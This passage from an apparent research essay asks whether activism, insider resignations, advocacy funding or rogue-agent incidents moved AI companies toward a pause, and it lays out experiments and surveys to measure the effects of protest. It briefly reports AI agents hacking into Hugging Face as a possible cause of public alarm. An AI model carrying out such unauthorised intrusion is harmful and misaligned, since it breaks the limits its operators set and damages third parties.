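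The main rival explanation is that the behaviour of AI systems frightened people. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face two months before Amodei's essay. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August that year. The story that worked with men and women of both ideologies began with familiar complaints such as jobs and data centres, went on to the Hugging Face attack, and then turned to a future catastrophe. The attack may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Finding out how much the attack contributed would require testing the same story without it.

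Search data gave an earlier hint that events move the public more than appeals do. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 pause letter, the statement on extinction risk and an international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. However, those deaths drew attention to a danger other than extinction, and searches are a better measure of curiosity than of belief.

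The Hugging Face attack cannot explain the whole change. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* appeared before the attack became public, and it mentions that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had sounded open to a collective pause.

Warnings from insiders are another possible explanation. Executives depend on their researchers and lose something when one resigns, whereas they don't depend on protesters. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same month as Amodei's essay. But employees also read about rogue agents and walk past protesters on their way to work, so these may have partly prompted the insiders' warnings.

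Quiet advocacy had far more money behind it than protest did. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. People from that effort found work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. The Future of Life Institute's grant to PauseAI US was $200,000. A decade of steady spending could explain why many insiders were receptive, but it explains less well why the change came in 2026.

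Companies may also have had commercial motives. A firm that expects regulation may prefer to propose the terms itself, and a slowdown that binds everyone stops rivals from catching up.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Activism | Former staff recall executives discussing the protests; companies with protesters outside moved sooner than similar companies without them |
| Rogue-agent incidents | Drafts of company statements became stronger just after the attack |
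| Insider warnings | Executives changed position after staff resigned or threatened to |
| Quiet advocacy | Many of the letter's signatories came through donor-funded programmes |
| Commercial interest | Statements followed a change in a company's lead over its rivals, or the approach of a new law |

Several of these causes probably worked together. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a 2025 Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence, argues that dramatic events mostly amplify existing movements, as Chernobyl did for the anti-nuclear movement. It also notes that Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity soon dropped out of the news. Hinton is far more eminent than Coxon, so the greater response to Coxon probably had more to do with timing than with the speaker.

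If people needed both an incident to make the danger plausible and a group through which to act on it, dividing the credit between the incident and the group by percentage would not mean much. A campaigner can reasonably say that protest groups were ready when the news came, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that protest changed the companies' minds.

### What PauseAI's sign-ups measure

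Before the Hugging Face attack, about 50 people a week were volunteering for PauseAI, judging by the figures in Formosa Deportiva. The later jump from about 100 to 681 a week suggests that news drove activism, while a campaigner would want to show the reverse.

PauseAI was already growing, but far too slowly to explain the jump. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* discusses the group's claim that its protests double in size every seven months, which is about 2 per cent growth a week. Growth at that rate would matter more in polls taken a year apart, because the protests would more than triple in size between them.

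PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that same week could explain part of the jump. The group could check by comparing sign-ups in France, Britain and Germany with those elsewhere. The split in this table is invented, though the totals match the reported figures.

| Weekly sign-ups | Before the resignation | Week of the resignation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and Germany | 30 | 200 | 6.7 times |
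| All other countries | 70 | 481 | 6.9 times |

With these numbers, the protests would appear to have added nothing, because sign-ups grew just as fast in countries without protests. If sign-ups had grown from 30 to 411 in the three countries with protests and from 70 to 270 in the others, the protests would be a plausible cause of some of the increase.

Volunteering is also weak evidence of what someone believes. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told a reporter that leafleting outside Brixton station in London had never been easier, with someone stopping to talk every few minutes. But people told him they were worried about cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices, and it was mostly the younger ones who mentioned AI killing everyone. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a charity resisting data centres, grew its list of supporters from 400 to 4,000. A general mood against AI may have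 helped every group, whatever its message.

PauseAI supplied the sign-up figures and has a reason to publicise good ones. A commenter on its funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, asked how PauseAI would tell volunteers that it had money only until October. Outsiders could trust the figures more if PauseAI published them every week, including bad weeks.

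### An experiment on protest tactics

To separate the effect of a protest from the week's news, a researcher could randomly give each participant one of four short news reports:

- *No protest:* an AI company is developing a more powerful model, and the report explains why some researchers think such systems could escape human control.
- *Lawful march:* the same report, plus a paragraph about members of a campaign group marching past the company's office.
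- *Blockade:* the same report, plus a paragraph about members of the group chaining the office doors and police arresting them.
- *Hunger strike:* the same report, plus a paragraph about members of the group refusing food outside the office.

The explanation of the danger must be identical in all four reports. Otherwise, a march could seem more persuasive than a blockade simply because its report contained a better argument. The three protest reports should also give the group the same name and the same demand, such as a pause if rival companies pause too.

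The Australian and British experiments that DeWeerdt describes are a useful model for wording an AI experiment. But the AI experiment should leave out their references to spray paint, because Stop AI's members chained doors, and participants might react more to the damage than to the obstruction.

Everyone would then read the same short article about an invented expert at a policy institute, who says AI could be catastrophic and recommends independent safety tests. She has no connection with the protesters. If people trust her less after reading about the blockade, that is a negative radical flank effect on credibility. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues did not measure effects on credibility.

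A fifth group should read about something unrelated, such as a new library. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this group puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for those who read the warning without a protest and 23 per cent for those who read about the blockade. The blockade report would then have raised the average estimate by three percentage points compared with no news about AI, which is two points less than the warning alone. The three-point gain would matter to activists who could not get into the news any other way, while the two-point loss would matter to an expert who was going to be interviewed anyway.

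#### What to measure

To measure *belief*, a study should ask about probability, such as how likely people think it is, from 0 to 100 per cent, that AI will cause human extinction this century. Hoes and Gilardi realised after their February experiment that asking what AI was "capable of causing" might mix up how likely a disaster was with how bad it would be. They asked about likelihood and severity separately in later experiments, and a protest study should do the same.

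To measure *trust*, researchers need to ask about the expert by name, covering at least her competence and honesty. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes a scale that researchers have used to study how Americans see AI scientists. It covers credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. Its questions are about scientists as a group, so a researcher would have to adapt them to one person and check that they still work.

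The answers would be more convincing if participants also made a real choice, such as whether to sign a petition for safety tests or give part of their payment to the expert's institute. Half of them should answer the questions about belief first and the other half the questions about trust, in case one set influences answers to the other.

At the end of the experiment, the researcher should ask participants which organisation the expert belongs to and what the protesters did. The researcher could then check whether participants who confuse the expert's organisation with the protesters trust the expert less. The main analysis should include these participants, because people who make the same mistake outside the experiment also form opinions about experts.

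#### How many people to recruit

A small study could easily miss an effect that matters. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. They also usually accept a 5 per cent risk of mistaking chance for an effect in either direction. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

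n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. Cohen's d, written as d, is the size of the effect in standard deviations. Because the formula squares d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect to detect (d) | People per group | Total for four groups | Total for five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
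| 0.10 | 1,570 | 6,280 | 7,850 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 2,800 | 3,500 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 1,560 | 1,950 |
| 0.30 | 175 | 700 | 875 |

An effect of 0.15 standard deviations is a sensible target. If people's estimates of the chance of extinction had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, this would be a change of 4.5 points, which is enough to matter to an expert or a campaigner. The target is also close to the gain in support for moderates that Simpson and colleagues found.

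The researcher has to compare each protest report with the no-protest report on both belief and trust, which makes six tests. If no tactic had any effect, the chance that at least one test would falsely show one could be as high as 26 per cent. A strict correction for this would raise the required sample from 700 to about 1,080 people per group. The researcher could instead name one main comparison in advance, such as the effect of a blockade on trust, and treat the others as exploratory.

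Asking people about AI a week or two before they read anything would reduce the number of participants needed. If their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7, about 360 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15. The gap matters because someone who has just estimated the chance of extinction may repeat the same number to seem consistent.

Comparing audiences requires a larger sample. The researcher would need about 2,800 people per group to detect a difference of 0.15 between a blockade's effects on conservatives and on liberals. A study with 700 people per group that finds no party difference therefore provides very little evidence about polarisation.

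Recruiting 3,500 participants would cost a modest $14,000 to $29,000, not counting the researchers' time, at the prices in a Social Change Lab proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek grants. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for message experiments in the United States and Britain. That is about $4 or $8 a person, depending on whether the 1,600 covers each country or both. The proposal also planned eight versions of the message. With 1,600 people, each version would have a group of 200, which is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more.

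### A before-and-after panel

An experiment can show how people react after reading about a protest, but not how many people would have noticed it. To measure that, a researcher has to survey the same people before and after a real protest and compare them with similar people elsewhere.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) illustrates why the comparison matters. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk and discussion about a book, co-written by Soares, that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median risk estimate after the event was 70 per cent. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and none raised them.

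The event probably changed some newcomers' minds, since little else could have done so in one evening. But the audience had chosen to attend, so the 70 per cent figure is almost no guide to what the public would conclude after hearing the same talk. Attendees may also have given answers they thought the speaker wanted, and nobody knows whether the change lasted. The effect of a day-long protest would be much harder to isolate without a comparison group, because other news about AI arrives all the time.

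To measure the effect of a march in San Francisco, a researcher could survey people there and in a similar city without a march, questioning the same people a week before, a few days after and two months later. Suppose average belief in the danger rose from 20 to 24 per cent in San Francisco and from 21 to 24 per cent in the other city. The three-point rise in the other city is an estimate of how much belief would have risen in San Francisco without the march, so the estimated effect of the march is one point. The Just Stop Oil panel had no such comparison group.

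This calculation assumes that belief would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both cities. Several surveys before the march would help to check that. Published polls are a poor substitute because accounts of the trend conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60 per cent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that it fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, although both draw on research by the Seismic Foundation. The questions may have differed, so it would help to ask exactly the same one in every survey.

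The biggest difficulty is that few people notice most AI protests. If one resident in ten heard about the march, and those residents' belief in the danger rose by 0.15 standard deviations, the city's average would rise by only 0.015. Detecting that would require surveying about 70,000 people in each city, by the same formula. Also asking people about AI before the march could reduce the number, but the survey would still be more than an AI protest group could afford.

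A panel therefore makes sense only for a protest that receives heavy coverage, or for people who are certain to notice it. Employees of the company are one such group, but too few would respond to give a precise estimate. Interviews with 30 employees might be more useful than a survey, because the employees could say whether colleagues discussed the protest and what it made them think.

Protest groups could also run a cheap test of their own. PauseAI could list 20 towns where volunteers are ready to march, choose ten at random to go ahead, and have the other ten wait three months. It could then compare sign-ups and local news reports in the two sets of towns. Twenty towns would be too few to detect a small effect but enough to detect a large one. A national event such as Coxon's resignation would reach both sets, so it should not bias the comparison.

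### How each design can mislead

The experiment on protest reports could mislead in several ways:

- *Forced attention:* everyone reads the report, so the researcher should combine the effect on each reader with an estimate of how many people such a protest reaches.
- *Clear labels:* participants learn exactly who did what, so some should read only that "AI protesters" blocked the door.
- *Short delay:* reactions measured within minutes may fade, as Social Change Lab thinks they do after disruptive animal rights protests. A second survey two weeks later would help. If a quarter of participants dropped out, the researcher would have to start with about 930 people per group to keep 700.
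- *One report per tactic:* people may react to a detail, such as the age of the hunger striker. Several versions of each report would reduce this problem.
- *Wrong audience:* members of an online panel may react differently from legislators' staff.
- *Date:* people who took part before the Hugging Face attack might answer differently now. News during the experiment reaches every group equally, so it does not bias the comparison, but it may make everyone harder to move.

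The panel has other weaknesses:

- *Local events:* layoffs or an AI company's stock-market listing may affect San Francisco more than the comparison city.
- *Spillover:* people in the comparison city may see the protest on national news or Instagram, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.
- *Being surveyed:* someone who has just answered questions about AI protest may pay more attention to the next one. The researcher can check by also questioning new people after the march.
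- *Dropping out:* people who find the subject silly may not answer again, leaving a more worried sample.
- *Self-reported exposure:* people who already fear AI are more likely to notice and remember a march, which can make it look more persuasive than it was.

The two designs may also produce results that seem to contradict each other. If the experiment found that a blockade lowered trust in the expert, but a panel found no change after a real blockade, the most likely reason is that few people heard about the real one. In that case, a moderate group should worry less about small blockades than about the first one to lead the national news.
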